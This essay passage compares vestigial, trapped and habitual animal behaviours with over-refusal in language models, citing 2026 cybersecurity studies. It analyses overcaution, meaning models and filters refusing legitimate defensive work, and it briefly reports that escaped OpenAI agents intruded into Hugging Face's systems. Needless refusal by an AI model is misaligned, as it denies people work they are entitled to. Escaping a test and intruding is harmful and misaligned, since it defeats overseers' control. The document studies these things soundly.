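An eye or an armour plate needs energy every day, whether or not the animal uses it. A response to snakes needs little more than the upkeep of some nerve cells until the animal sees a snake or mistakes a stick for one. Selection against the response is therefore weaker, and a dormant behaviour can seem lost when it isn't. Moose that grow up without predators are less watchful, but Lahti and colleagues report that mothers quickly become more vigilant after wolves kill their calves. Low upkeep and dormancy explain the squirrels' behaviour much better than that of the crickets, which make the movements of singing without any danger to trigger them.

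A more promising explanation for the crickets is that singing shares nerve circuits with behaviours they still need. In crabs and their relatives, some nerve cells control both chewing and swallowing, so a mutation that abolished one kind of chewing would probably make it hard to swallow. Rhythmic circuits of this kind also drive a cricket's wings. *Lesions of abdominal connectives reveal a conserved organization of the calling song* describes cutting the same nerve connection in four cricket species, including the one in Hawaii. All four lost the normal structure of their song. This similarity suggests that the circuit has changed little as the species evolved, though it doesn't show which other behaviours depend on the circuit.

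A useless trait can persist because a gene that affects it also affects a useful trait. Lahti and colleagues call this buttressing pleiotropy, where pleiotropy means that one gene affects several traits. They considered it likely for behaviour because perception and decision-making serve many purposes at once, but in 2009 they knew of no direct demonstration in a natural population.

Losing a body part can also protect the behaviour that went with it. A cricket that moves silent wings still wastes energy, but it no longer attracts the fly, which was the greatest danger of singing. Similarly, a snake with no rattle can shake its tail without giving itself away.

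This protection can explain why the movement survives after the organ is lost, but not why the organ was lost first. In Hawaii, at least five genetically distinct kinds of male cricket have become silent, and all of them still move their wings as if to sing. Rayner and colleagues know of no case there in which males became silent by losing the movement. Shared circuits may explain this order. A mutation can ruin a wing's sound-producing ridges and leave the rest of the cricket working, whereas one that ruined the singing circuit might also disrupt other movements.

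The biologist Daniel Blumstein proposed a related explanation, the multipredator hypothesis, for why defences against predators persist. Most prey animals have several predators and use many of the same defences against all of them, such as alertness, caution and the ability to run. According to the hypothesis, if one predator disappears, selection by the others still maintains the full set of defences, including responses to the missing predator. The hypothesis implies that defences should decay quickly once the last predator has gone.

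Tammar wallabies, small relatives of the kangaroo, fit both halves of the hypothesis. Lahti and colleagues conclude from studies of the species that even a single remaining predator can maintain its defences. A population isolated from all predators for only 130 years had become worse at recognising them and no longer adjusted its watchfulness to group size.

But other predators can't preserve a specialised response for ever. Arctic ground squirrels still have to watch for lynx, but they no longer treat snakes as dangerous. The hypothesis also makes it harder to decide what counts as vestigial. A squirrel's general wariness is still useful if there are hawks around, even if its response to rattlesnakes is not. Gopher snakes also remain at some of the sites without rattlesnakes, so much of the response to snakes may still be useful there.

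### Behaviours that disappeared quickly

The cases that Rayner and colleagues and Lahti and colleagues collected include fast losses as well as long survivals:

| Animal | What changed | Time since the change | What happened to the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern quoll, a small Australian marsupial | Conservationists kept a population on an island | 13 generations | Lost defences against predators |
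| Water flea | Fewer fish hunted it | About 10 years | Most lineages stopped responding to the smell of fish |
| Tammar wallaby | No predators | 130 years | Weaker recognition and altered vigilance |
| Impala, wildebeest and warthog | No lions | Up to about 20 generations | Reacted to lions' calls as strongly as before |
| Village weaver, an African bird taken to Hispaniola | No cuckoos | At least 100 to 200 years | Still rejected foreign eggs |
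| Threespine stickleback | Few predatory fish in its lakes | Up to 20,000 years | Little or no general reduction in defences |

Water fleas count against the idea that occasional use protects a behaviour. Their dormant eggs can survive in mud for years, and researchers hatched eggs from layers laid down at different times. Of 10 lineages from a period when fish were plentiful, 6 changed their response to light when they detected chemical traces of fish. Only 1 of 10 did so from a layer about ten years younger, when fish were scarce again. The behaviour became much rarer within a decade even though water fleas perform it only when something triggers it. With ten lineages from each period, some of the drop could be due to chance, and the ability had not vanished, since one lineage still responded.

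The hoofed animals' reaction to lions is weak evidence in the other direction. Twenty generations are too few for mutation to have a noticeable effect, and few even for selection unless the behaviour greatly reduced survival or reproduction, or many animals already lacked it. The weavers on Hispaniola now lay less distinctive eggs, so they are worse at spotting a stranger's egg even though their ability to recognise and reject eggs seems intact. A casual observer would see fewer rejections and might conclude that the behaviour had decayed.

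Behaviour can also change faster than the body. *Behavioural plasticity compensates for adaptive loss of cricket song* (Schneider, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment comparing replicate populations of singing and silent crickets. Both sexes moved about more when there was no song to guide them, and the silent populations produced about as many offspring as the singing ones. The crickets adjusted their movement straight away, even though they kept another habit that was now useless.

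It is uncertain whether behaviours generally outlast body parts. Many biologists have noticed the pattern, but Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that it "has not been subject to quantitative analysis". The examples may also be a biased sample. An animal that defends itself against an extinct enemy is a puzzle worth publishing, but a lost behaviour usually leaves no trace, whereas a lost organ often leaves a stump, an empty socket or a fossil. A fair test would start from a list of environmental changes, chosen without knowing the outcome, and record what happened to each behaviour and body part afterwards.

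### Which behaviours should last longest

The arithmetic and the proposed causes lead to three predictions. Other things being equal, a useless behaviour should last longer if it does little harm to fitness each time, if animals rarely have occasion to perform it, and if it shares genes or nerve circuits with something they still need. The first two conditions both lower s, so one can partly make up for the lack of the other. For example, a harmful reaction to a very rare event may reduce fitness less over a lifetime than a slight twitch that happens every minute.

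Selection does not act on a behaviour that is rare and does little harm, but mutations still break the genes behind it, so it should fade over tens or hundreds of thousands of generations. An entangled behaviour, which depends on the same genes as a useful one, could last as long as the useful one does, because animals with broken copies of those genes leave fewer young and selection keeps removing the mutations. The Arctic squirrels fit this prediction, since they kept the sand-throwing that they need for digging but lost the ability to recognise snakes.

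The predictions differ more clearly for silent singing, which uses a lot of energy and which crickets do often. It should disappear if behaviours persist because they use little energy or are rarely performed, but stay if they persist because they are entangled with useful ones. Fifty generations are too few to tell which explanation is right, though several hundred might be enough. Lahti and colleagues point out that selection could also eventually loosen the connection between a useless behaviour and a useful one, because an animal that kept the useful one without spending energy on the other would have an advantage.

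Anyone applying these predictions to trained models would need to measure a behaviour's disadvantages, frequency and entanglement separately, which biologists have seldom managed. Lahti and colleagues found too little information about traits' disadvantages, and often about timing, to test predictions of how quickly different traits decay. Thirteen years later, Rayner and colleagues found that most proposed explanations for particular behaviours still lacked direct evidence, partly because few researchers had studied the genes involved.

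## Traps, by-products and habits: other reasons a behaviour misfires

A behaviour can persist and do harm without being a vestige. It may still have a useful purpose, but something new in the environment triggers it at the wrong time, or it may never have had a purpose. The right remedy depends on the cause. A turtle that swallows plastic bags because they look like jellyfish would be no better off without its appetite for jellyfish, since they are still food.

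### Cues that stop being reliable

Male giant jewel beetles look for mates that are large, reddish-brown and bumpy. This worked well until Australians began throwing away short brown beer bottles with bumps around the base. Males mobbed the bottles and ignored the fertile females nearby. The manufacturer later changed the design, and Robertson and Blumstein report in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* that the males went back to mating with females.

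The bottles were an evolutionary trap. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) uses the term when a cue that used to lead animals to a good decision no longer does, typically because people have suddenly altered the environment. It calls the trap ecological if the decision is where to live. Mating was as valuable to the beetles as before, but brown bumps no longer reliably indicated a female.

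Robertson and Blumstein require evidence of a trap to show that animals choose the bad option at least as readily as a better one, and that those choosing it survive or reproduce less well. Animals prefer the worse option in a severe trap and have no preference in an equal-preference trap. Only 43 of the 594 papers they collected met this standard for a species whose conservation status was known.

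The best-known suspected trap is the plastic bag that looks like a jellyfish. *Exploiting common senses* cites an estimate that 52% of the world's sea turtles have swallowed plastic. Schuyler, Wilcox and colleagues (2014), in *Mistaken identity?*, compared debris from the guts of 16 stranded green turtles with debris from nearby beaches. They scored each piece for flexibility from 1 (breaks before bending) to 3 (bends easily). The average was about 1.8 on the beaches and 2.5 in the turtles. The swallowed pieces were also more see-through. Both differences fit the jellyfish explanation, as long as beach litter is a fair sample of what the turtles met at sea.

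Turtles may also swallow plastic by accident. *Multiple approaches to meso- and macroplastics and the food habitat* suggests that green turtles around Japan's Ogasawara Islands, which eat seaweed, may take in plastic mixed with their food. In that case no cue has misled them, so making plastic look less like jellyfish wouldn't help.

Even an animal with good eyesight will sometimes confuse food with rubbish, because they can look alike. In *Plastic ingestion as an evolutionary trap*, Santos, Machovsky-Capuska and Andrades describe a threshold of resemblance above which an animal accepts an item as food. The threshold that selection favours depends on how much harm an animal suffers by eating something bad and how much it loses by rejecting something good. Starving animals and species that eat many kinds of food should be less choosy. Plastic adds many bad items to the sea, and some resemble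 food closely enough to pass a threshold that worked well before.

An animal can also err in the other direction by avoiding something harmless, which is closer to an unnecessary refusal. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* gives the example of animals that flee from passing tourists. To learn from such a mistake, an animal must experience the outcome and connect it with its choice. A frog that lays eggs in a pond and leaves never finds out that the pond dried up. Similarly, a released language model that refuses a request usually gets no report of what the user did next, and its weights wouldn't change if it did.

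### Mismatch is a wider idea

Biologists also speak of evolutionary mismatch between an organism and its surroundings. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) defines this as a change in the environment that prevents a trait from producing the effects for which selection favoured it, or makes it worse at producing them. A trap is a mismatch in which the organism misreads its surroundings. For example, bacteria that use the Earth's magnetic field to swim down, away from oxygen, would swim up towards it if moved to the other hemisphere.

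A trait can also misfire without a misleading cue. Pale peppered moths were hard to see on lichen-covered trees in England until factory pollution killed the lichen and exposed dark bark. The moths' wings developed as before but no longer hid them, and better perception wouldn't have changed the wings' colour.

Mismatch needn't be bad for the animal. Mice that live where there are no cats can't use their ability to escape from cats, but they are better off, and Cofnas still counts this as mismatch. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and colleagues reserve the word for harmful cases, which is closer to everyday usage but makes it harder to ask whether a given change did harm.

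Snowshoe hares show why the question should stay open. They turn white for winter, and as snow cover shrinks, a white hare may find itself on brown ground. *Snowshoe hares display limited phenotypic plasticity to mismatch in seasonal camouflage* (Zimova, Mills and colleagues, 2014) reports no evidence that nearly 200 hares observed in Montana changed their behaviour when their coats didn't match the background. Despite the risk of mismatch, white fur still helped hares in at least one population. *Does coat colour influence survival?* (Oli, Kenney and colleagues, 2023) analyses records of 4,494 hares over 43 years in the Yukon, where snow usually lies for seven or eight months. Hares with whiter coats in autumn survived the winter better, although autumn coats there had been getting browner by about half a percentage point a year.

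The closest engineering term to mismatch is "out of distribution", which means that a model is working in conditions that differ from those covered in training. The term describes only the conditions, not the cause of the model's behaviour. A refusal in an unfamiliar setting might be a vestige, a trap or exactly what the developer would want.

### By-products and new uses

The sound of a heartbeat is a by-product, a trait that spread along with something useful and not for any effect of its own. Selection favoured hearts that pumped blood, and their valves happen to make a sound when they close. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared such traits to spandrels, the tapering spaces left where rounded arches meet beneath a dome. Artists have filled these spaces so well that a visitor might suppose the architect designed them for the paintings. Gould and Lewontin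 thought many biologists made the same mistake about animals by inventing a purpose for every feature.

Supervised fine-tuning probably produces many by-products. Suppose the people who write example refusals for a model nearly always begin with "I'm sorry". Training raises the probability of every word in the examples, so it reinforces the apology as directly as the refusal. The apology is still a by-product if the writers included it only out of habit, but not if they included it to be polite, because it then had a purpose of its own.

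Whether a behaviour counts as a trap or a by-product also depends on how one describes it. Cofnas recounts that a male mallard raised by greylag geese alongside other mallards will grow up to flock with mallards but court geese. Described as courting geese, the behaviour looks like a by-product, because selection never favoured it. It looks like a trap if we describe it as courting birds that resemble the mother who raised him, which selection did favour. The second description is more useful because it predicts that a drake raised by ducks would court ducks.

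When a model refuses to explain how to kill a stuck computer process, a tester can ask how to "terminate" it instead. If the model answers, the word "kill" was the cue, and the developer can check whether training rewarded refusing requests that contain it. If the model still refuses, the cause may be a general increase in caution that nobody intended to extend to programming.

A trait can also gain a use after it has spread for some other reason, which biologists call exaptation or co-option. The usual example is feathers, which may first have kept animals warm. *Defining mental disorder. Exploring the 'natural function' approach* uses them to show how awkward it is to define a trait by its original purpose. A bird with a broken wing can't fly, but the feathers on the wing still keep it warm, so judging the wing only by that original function would mean saying nothing was wrong with it.

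By-products can acquire uses too. Doctors listen to the heart to find faulty valves, although that use doesn't explain why hearts make a noise. For a language model, co-option would mean that people now keep a behaviour for its new use. Suppose the court with the translation model comes to value the human translator who steps in when the model refuses, and asks the developer to keep the refusals. The refusals then have a new function. If nobody has noticed the benefit, it is a lucky side effect, and a later update could remove it by accident.

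### When refusing is the better bet

The weighing of two errors that Santos and colleagues describe for feeding applies to refusals as well. Let B be the cost of refusing a harmless request, H the cost of helping with a harmful one, and p the chance that the request is harmful. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, because it does damage only when the request is harmless. Helping has an expected cost of pH. Refusing is therefore better when

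p > B / (B + H)

If H is five times B, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. A model doesn't have to calculate this, because training that penalises the two errors in these proportions will push it towards roughly the same policy, at least for the mix of requests it was trained on.

Suppose a model has learned to refuse requests for code that breaks into computers. In a public chat app, 200 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and 180 of these ask for such code. Another 120 requests for it are harmless and come from students and hobbyists. So 60% of the requests with this cue are harmful, which is far above the threshold. Refusing all 300 loses 120B, while answering them all would lose 180 times 5B, or 900B.

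A company then gives the same model to its security team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weak points. Only 20 of the team's 10,000 requests are harmful, perhaps because an intruder is using a colleague's account, and 18 of those ask for break-in code. But 1,782 of the harmless requests ask for it too, so only 1% of the requests with this cue are harmful. Refusing all 1,800 loses 1,782B and answering them all loses 90B, so refusing, which was the right policy in the chat app, now loses about twenty times as much as answering.

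| | Public chat app | Security team |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with the cue | 180 | 18 |
| Harmless requests with the cue | 120 | 1,782 |
| Chance that the cue signals harm | 60% | 1% |
| Cost of refusing them all | 120B | 1,782B |
| Cost of answering them all | 900B | 90B |

This is a trap and not a vestige, because stopping the intruder is as valuable as it ever was, but the cue picks out mostly the wrong people. A better cue would restore the benefit. Suppose that 12 of the 18 harmful requests name a target outside the company, and that only 18 of the 1,782 harmless ones do. Of those 30 requests, 40% are harmful, so the model should refuse them. It would wrongly refuse 18 harmless requests and wrongly help with 6 harmful ones, for a total loss of 48B, just over half the loss from answering everything.

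If the team moves to a sealed laboratory, the code can attack only disposable copies of the company's systems. Helping with a malicious request then harms nobody, so H is zero and the threshold rises to 100%. The refusal is a vestige in this setting because it can't be worthwhile, however accurate the cue is.

The four-part test for vestigial dispositions doesn't separate the two cases by itself, since refusing does more harm than good in both. Separating them also requires asking whether the behaviour would be worth having in each setting if it responded only to the right cases. It would be for the security team but not for the sealed laboratory.

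A large number of false alarms doesn't prove that there is a trap, either. If helping with one harmful request did more than 99 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, refusal would be right even if only 1% of requests were harmful. That might be true of requests for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Even a carefully measured refusal rate can't show whether there is a trap without some estimate of B and H. People will disagree about these estimates, especially when the developer would take the blame for a disaster and users lose out from refusals.

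### Rats that work for food they don't want

Evolution shaped most of the behaviours described so far, but an animal can also acquire a pointless behaviour within its own lifetime. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats one kind of food for pressing a lever and another kind for nothing. They then taught some rats to dislike the food they had earned, and the others to dislike the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, it delivered no food, so they couldn't learn anything new about what pressing would bring. The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than the others, evidently because they had learned that pressing produced that food and they no longer wanted it.

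Dickinson and colleagues first showed that extensive training can make rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want, according to de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Psychologists call this a habit, meaning that the situation triggers the action whatever the outcome is now worth. They test for it by making the outcome less desirable and checking whether the action continues, a method called outcome devaluation.

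Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) ran a recent version with 27 mice and a flavoured drink, reported in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. They trained some of the mice for two days on the final schedule of rewards and the others for seven. Before one test, the mice could drink as much as they liked of the flavour they had been earning, and before another, they could fill up on a different flavour. The mice trained for two days pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. The mice trained for seven days pressed about equally in both tests.

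The researchers then made pressing counterproductive. A mouse received a drink every 20 seconds if it left the lever alone, but each press restarted the wait. The mice with more training pressed more and received fewer drinks. This test resembles reversed selection, whereas the earlier devaluation test resembles relaxed selection, in which a behaviour has only stopped being useful.

Repetition doesn't always produce a habit, though. In *Shifting the Balance*, five attempts to create habits in people through extra training all failed, including two that tried to replicate the only earlier success. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats with at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for alcohol when they had just drunk it freely. Predictability may matter more than the amount of practice. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and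 goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports experiments in which rats could earn food only while a tone was playing. The rats formed a habit if pressing earned food during every tone, but kept taking the food's value into account if it did so during only a random half of the tones, even though both groups had the same number of rewarded trials.

### Is a trained model more like a rat or a species?

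A language model resembles the rat in several ways. Reinforcement learning changes an individual system by making rewarded responses more likely, without anything having to breed or die. The devaluation test is also fairly similar to a model's situation after release, since researchers watch the system act and see what earlier training left behind. If anything, the model should be more persistent, because an unrewarded rat gradually stops pressing, while a model with fixed weights will respond to the thousandth request much as it did to the first.

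Supervised fine-tuning fits less well. Cofnas, following Millikan, notes that animals learn by repeating what brought a reward and by copying others, and that a copied behaviour has whatever function the learner saw it perform. Training examples of written refusals show a model the refusal but usually not what it achieved.

Habits in rats and models may also differ in how they carry over to new settings. Bouton found that habits depend heavily on the place where the animal acquired them. Rats that pressed a lever out of habit in one box took the value of the food into account again when they moved to another. If models were like this, trained refusals would become more sensible in unfamiliar settings. The worry about deployed models is nearly the opposite, that a refusal learned in one setting will turn up in another where it makes no sense.

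Evolution is the better comparison for a series of models over several years, in which a developer produces variants, keeps some and drops others. Even then, retraining an existing model is more like giving the same rat more lessons. For a single released model, learning within a lifetime seems the closer comparison, and it has the practical advantage of suggesting an experiment.

The experiment would test whether a refusal depends on what refusing achieves, without anyone having to decide whether the model wants anything. In the locked hospital pharmacy example, someone could ask the model 100 questions about lethal doses, then repeat them after explaining that only pharmacists can reach the terminal. If refusals fell from 90 to 10, the behaviour would be sensitive to its purpose. If they stayed at 90, it would be habitual in the psychologists' sense. But the model might respond to any reassuring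 remark, so a second set of questions should come with an irrelevant one, such as that the pharmacy has passed its fire inspection, just as Adams and Dickinson made some of their rats dislike the wrong food.

### Questions that separate the explanations

A habit can be a vestige at the same time. The extensively trained rat learned to press because pressing brought food it wanted, the food has lost its value, and the pressing continues. "Vestige" describes what happened to the behaviour's benefit, and "habit" describes how the animal controls it. The other explanations do compete, at least for a single behaviour in a single setting:

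| Possible explanations | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vestige or trap | Would the behaviour be worthwhile here if it responded only to the right cases? | Trap | Vestige |
| Vestige or by-product | Did selection or training ever favour the behaviour for an effect of its own? | Vestige | By-product |
| Vestige or co-opted trait | Does a new benefit now help to keep the behaviour going? | Co-opted trait | Vestige |
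| Trap or by-product | Did responding to this cue once pay? | Trap | By-product |
| Trap or co-opted trait | Does the behaviour now do more good than harm here? | Co-opted trait | Trap |
| By-product or co-opted trait | Has the behaviour gained a use for which selection or people now keep it? | Co-opted trait | By-product |
| Habit or goal-directed action | Does the behaviour weaken when its outcome loses value, before any new training? | Goal-directed action | Habit |

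A tester with access to the model can change a cue or devalue an outcome in an afternoon. Finding out what training once favoured is much harder, because it requires the developer's records or a second copy of the model trained without the suspected cause. Outsiders can therefore often show that a refusal is useless in their setting and which words trigger it, but not whether it is a vestige or a by-product.

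## Refusals that harm the people they should serve

In July 2026 an intruder was active for several days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its security staff had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and wanted to analyse it with language models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the log to commercial models, which run on the provider's computers. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety measures blocked the requests. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. With its help they finished the analysis in hours, and they say it would usually take days.

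The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models that had escaped from a test, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that failed the defenders. Forlini quotes Hugging Face's longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which says the two "refused a large part of that work".

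How much harm this did is unclear. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* cites the case as an example of a "safety penalty" on defenders and says the refusal delayed the response. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for the delay, and it mentions that the switch had the benefit of keeping the stolen credentials in the log on the company's computers. A smaller organisation that couldn't run a large model itself would have had fewer options. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack, but adds that "this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

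### Filters and trained refusals

A refusal is a trained habit only if it comes from the model's weights. The words "blocked" and "refused" could describe either such a refusal or a separate filter, and most of the evidence in the Hugging Face case points to filters.

Fable has several classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that they check every request and everything else the model reads, including files. A harmless question could therefore trigger one if it came with a log of attack commands. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model then usually answers instead. For customers who connect their own software to Fable, the request stops unless they have set up a substitute model.

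The Opus models have filters too. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, they block by default both work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and "dual use" work that defenders also do, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test it. Defenders can apply to have the dual-use block adjusted. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable returned with a new classifier on 1 July, eight days before the intrusion began. That timing also fits, but the classifier targeted one trick for getting around the safeguards, so it may have had nothing to do with the log.

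A filter's block looks different from a refusal that the model wrote. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton reproduces a block from April 2026, an error message stating that the request "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content", with a link for requesting an adjustment. A trained refusal is ordinary text that the model generates, such as "I can't help with that". Anyone with Hugging Face's records of the exchanges could probably count each kind.

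Trained refusals may still have played a part. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists influencing a model's training and enforcing policies in real time as separate layers of defence. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, says security professionals who have passed its checks may still meet "some model refusals and classifier blocks" in permitted work. The Hugging Face case is therefore good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender in an emergency, but weak evidence about trained habits.

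The block may not have been an over-refusal in the strict sense, which is a refusal of a request that the developer's own policy allows. Anthropic's page on Opus gives two examples of dual-use work, and reading a log is neither of them. But the October page lists incident response and malware analysis among the activities that verified professionals get access to, while anyone may triage security alerts. The filter might have misjudged the log, or it might have applied a policy that was too strict for the situation.

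Anthropic has changed Fable's filters at short notice. Willison quotes an Anthropic announcement from June 2026 that one of Fable's hidden safeguards would become visible to users that same week. Many classifiers are also trained models and can learn misleading cues. But a developer can change the score at which a classifier blocks a request, or exempt a customer, without changing the language model's weights.

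Soon after Fable's release, security researchers complained that its filters reacted to almost anything in their field. cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the example of a request for help reading a blog post. One of the researchers, Matt Suiche, thought the filters relied heavily on keywords and would treat a request to write secure code as security work. He still preferred that a developer start too strict and loosen the rules later.

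### Students under attack

Better evidence about trained refusals comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams of American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made to language models during the contest. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The researchers identified refusals from the wording of the replies, so they mostly measured what the models themselves wrote. They also counted replies that gave only vague advice as refusals, which makes their definition broader than most.

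The three models all date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6%. The models most often refused requests for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker can use them), at 43.8%. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and 18.9% for incident response. They refused none for log analysis, although that was what Hugging Face needed in 2026. Either the students' logs contained less alarming material, or something these older models didn't have, such as a newer filter, stopped Hugging Face's requests.

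The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of other requests. Matching on these keywords cannot explain most of the refusals, however. The percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained a listed word, and that nearly nine out of ten refusals were of requests without one.

Campbell and colleagues checked this by training simple programs to predict which requests the models had refused. They scored each program by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, so guessing scores 0.5. A program that used only the presence of attack words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 0.827. The models seem to have learned to refuse requests that are close in meaning to an attack, as a defender's questions are bound to be.

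If anything, telling the model that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. Students who said they were on the defending team, or that this was a sanctioned competition, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for everyone else. The rate was 50% for requests that also contained attack words, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of these. When the researchers reworded refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it on a second attempt.

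This is an accidental version of the pharmacy experiment, except that refusals rose instead of falling or staying level. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that models have learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers make them too. If so, the claim of authorisation has become a cue for refusal. That makes some sense, since anyone can type "I'm on the blue team", but it means that honest defenders can't overcome a refusal by explaining that they are authorised.

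More recent models also react to how a request begins. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models two requests for identical actions with different opening sentences. All three refused one and carried out the other. The researchers conclude that a refusal policy should ignore the stated purpose and judge the technical content. Their criteria are how much of an attack the model would perform, how much damage the attack could do, how much expertise it takes, how much the same help would benefit a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for it. These are roughly the quantities in the earlier threshold for when refusing is worthwhile. A request to explain commands that an intruder has already run would probably pass, because answering it would perform little of any new attack.

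Campbell and colleagues want models to take intent and authorisation into account, which sounds like the opposite advice. But they accept that users don't plainly state their real intentions, and they note that real security teams have formal roles that somebody can check. A provider could largely satisfy both groups by verifying the customer outside the conversation and judging the content within it.

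### How harmless wording comes to trigger refusals

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose how training could produce such mistakes. To teach refusal through supervised fine-tuning, a developer pairs harmful requests with refusals. One example in the paper is a request for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Training on this pair makes a refusal more likely after the whole request. Only the deception is harmful, but the request also contains "Can you help me" and "create a video", and nothing in the example shows the model which part matters. If nearly every training request that mentions a video ends in a refusal, the model can reduce its loss by refusing whenever a video comes up.

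Developers usually mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, which should correct the mistake. The quantity that training reduces is then

α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless requests)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. But the harmless examples correct only the associations they touch. Thousands of answered requests for recipes and poems teach the model that recipes and poems are safe, and may do little for videos.

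Xue and colleagues call the harmless wording that is left after removing the harm a refusal trigger. To find these triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request without the harmful part, and kept the result only if GPT-4o was willing to answer it. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of it "legally and securely". GPT-4o then produced three further versions, each less like the original. The researchers tested all of them on a version of Llama 3 that someone had previously altered to refuse very little:

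| Version of the harmless request | Refused before safety training | Refused after training on refusals alone (α = 1) | Refused after mixed training (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

A model trained on refusals alone refuses almost everything, so the results for mixed training are more informative. Rewording a request hardly changed how often the model refused as long as the content stayed the same, but removing details made refusals less frequent. This agrees with the finding from the student competition that meaning matters more than particular words. But the model still refused 45% of the most distant versions, compared with 2% before training. Either the training made it more cautious in general, or the triggers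 affect even requests that only distantly resemble the originals.

The researchers' remedy is to use the triggers themselves as the harmless examples, each paired with a helpful answer. The wording then appears with both refusals and answers, so it no longer predicts which one is right, and the model has to rely on the harmful part. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers:

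| Test on the altered Llama 3 | Before safety training | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The generic training was a weak baseline, because it left the model refusing 96% of school maths problems, which a developer would notice. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before safety training, but their figures for this model are above that level on every test of harmless requests. Still, their method did much better than the generic training with about one-ninetieth as many examples, which suggests that how closely the harmless examples resemble harmful ones matters far more than how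 many there are.

The remedy raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 1.4% to 8.0%. In a similar comparison using reinforcement learning, the share rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. Whether this is a good trade depends on who is asking and what they ask for. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 requests are harmful and that the model behaves as it did in tests of everyday and harmful requests. The matched examples would then prevent about 3,500 needless refusals and let through 13 more harmful answers, or one for every 270 refusals avoided. Most people would accept that if the harmful answers were fake testimonials, but not if they were working plans for a weapon.

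### Whether refusing more makes a model safer

Needless refusals would serve a purpose if safety always required them. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on harmful requests and on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. They report refusal rates for the harmless requests from 0.26% for a small DeepSeek model to 40.70% for an Indian model called Airavata, though their full results include a few lower rates, such as 0.04% for a Mistral model.

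Across the 21 models, the correlation between refusing harmless requests and helping with harmful ones was practically zero (−0.032). Airavata helped with 11.7% of the harmful requests despite its high refusal rate. A small Qwen model refused only 0.8% of the harmless requests and helped with 0.16% of the harmful ones. So a model can do well on both measures, and a high refusal rate is not evidence that people are safer.

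Removing refusals may still increase harmful help. The sample has only 21 models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41. The measurements of harmful help are also unreliable. Al Hasan and Biswas had two of the tested models grade all the responses, and the graders' scores correlated at 0.99 for needless refusals but only 0.356 for harmful help. Noise of this kind pushes a correlation towards zero.

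Comparing different models can also hide the trade-off that Xue and colleagues measured, which a developer faces when adjusting a single model. A skilled developer may produce a model that makes few errors of either kind, and a careless developer one that makes many of both, even if each faces that trade-off. The audit shows that better training can avoid much over-refusal, but not that retraining an existing model to refuse less would leave it equally safe.

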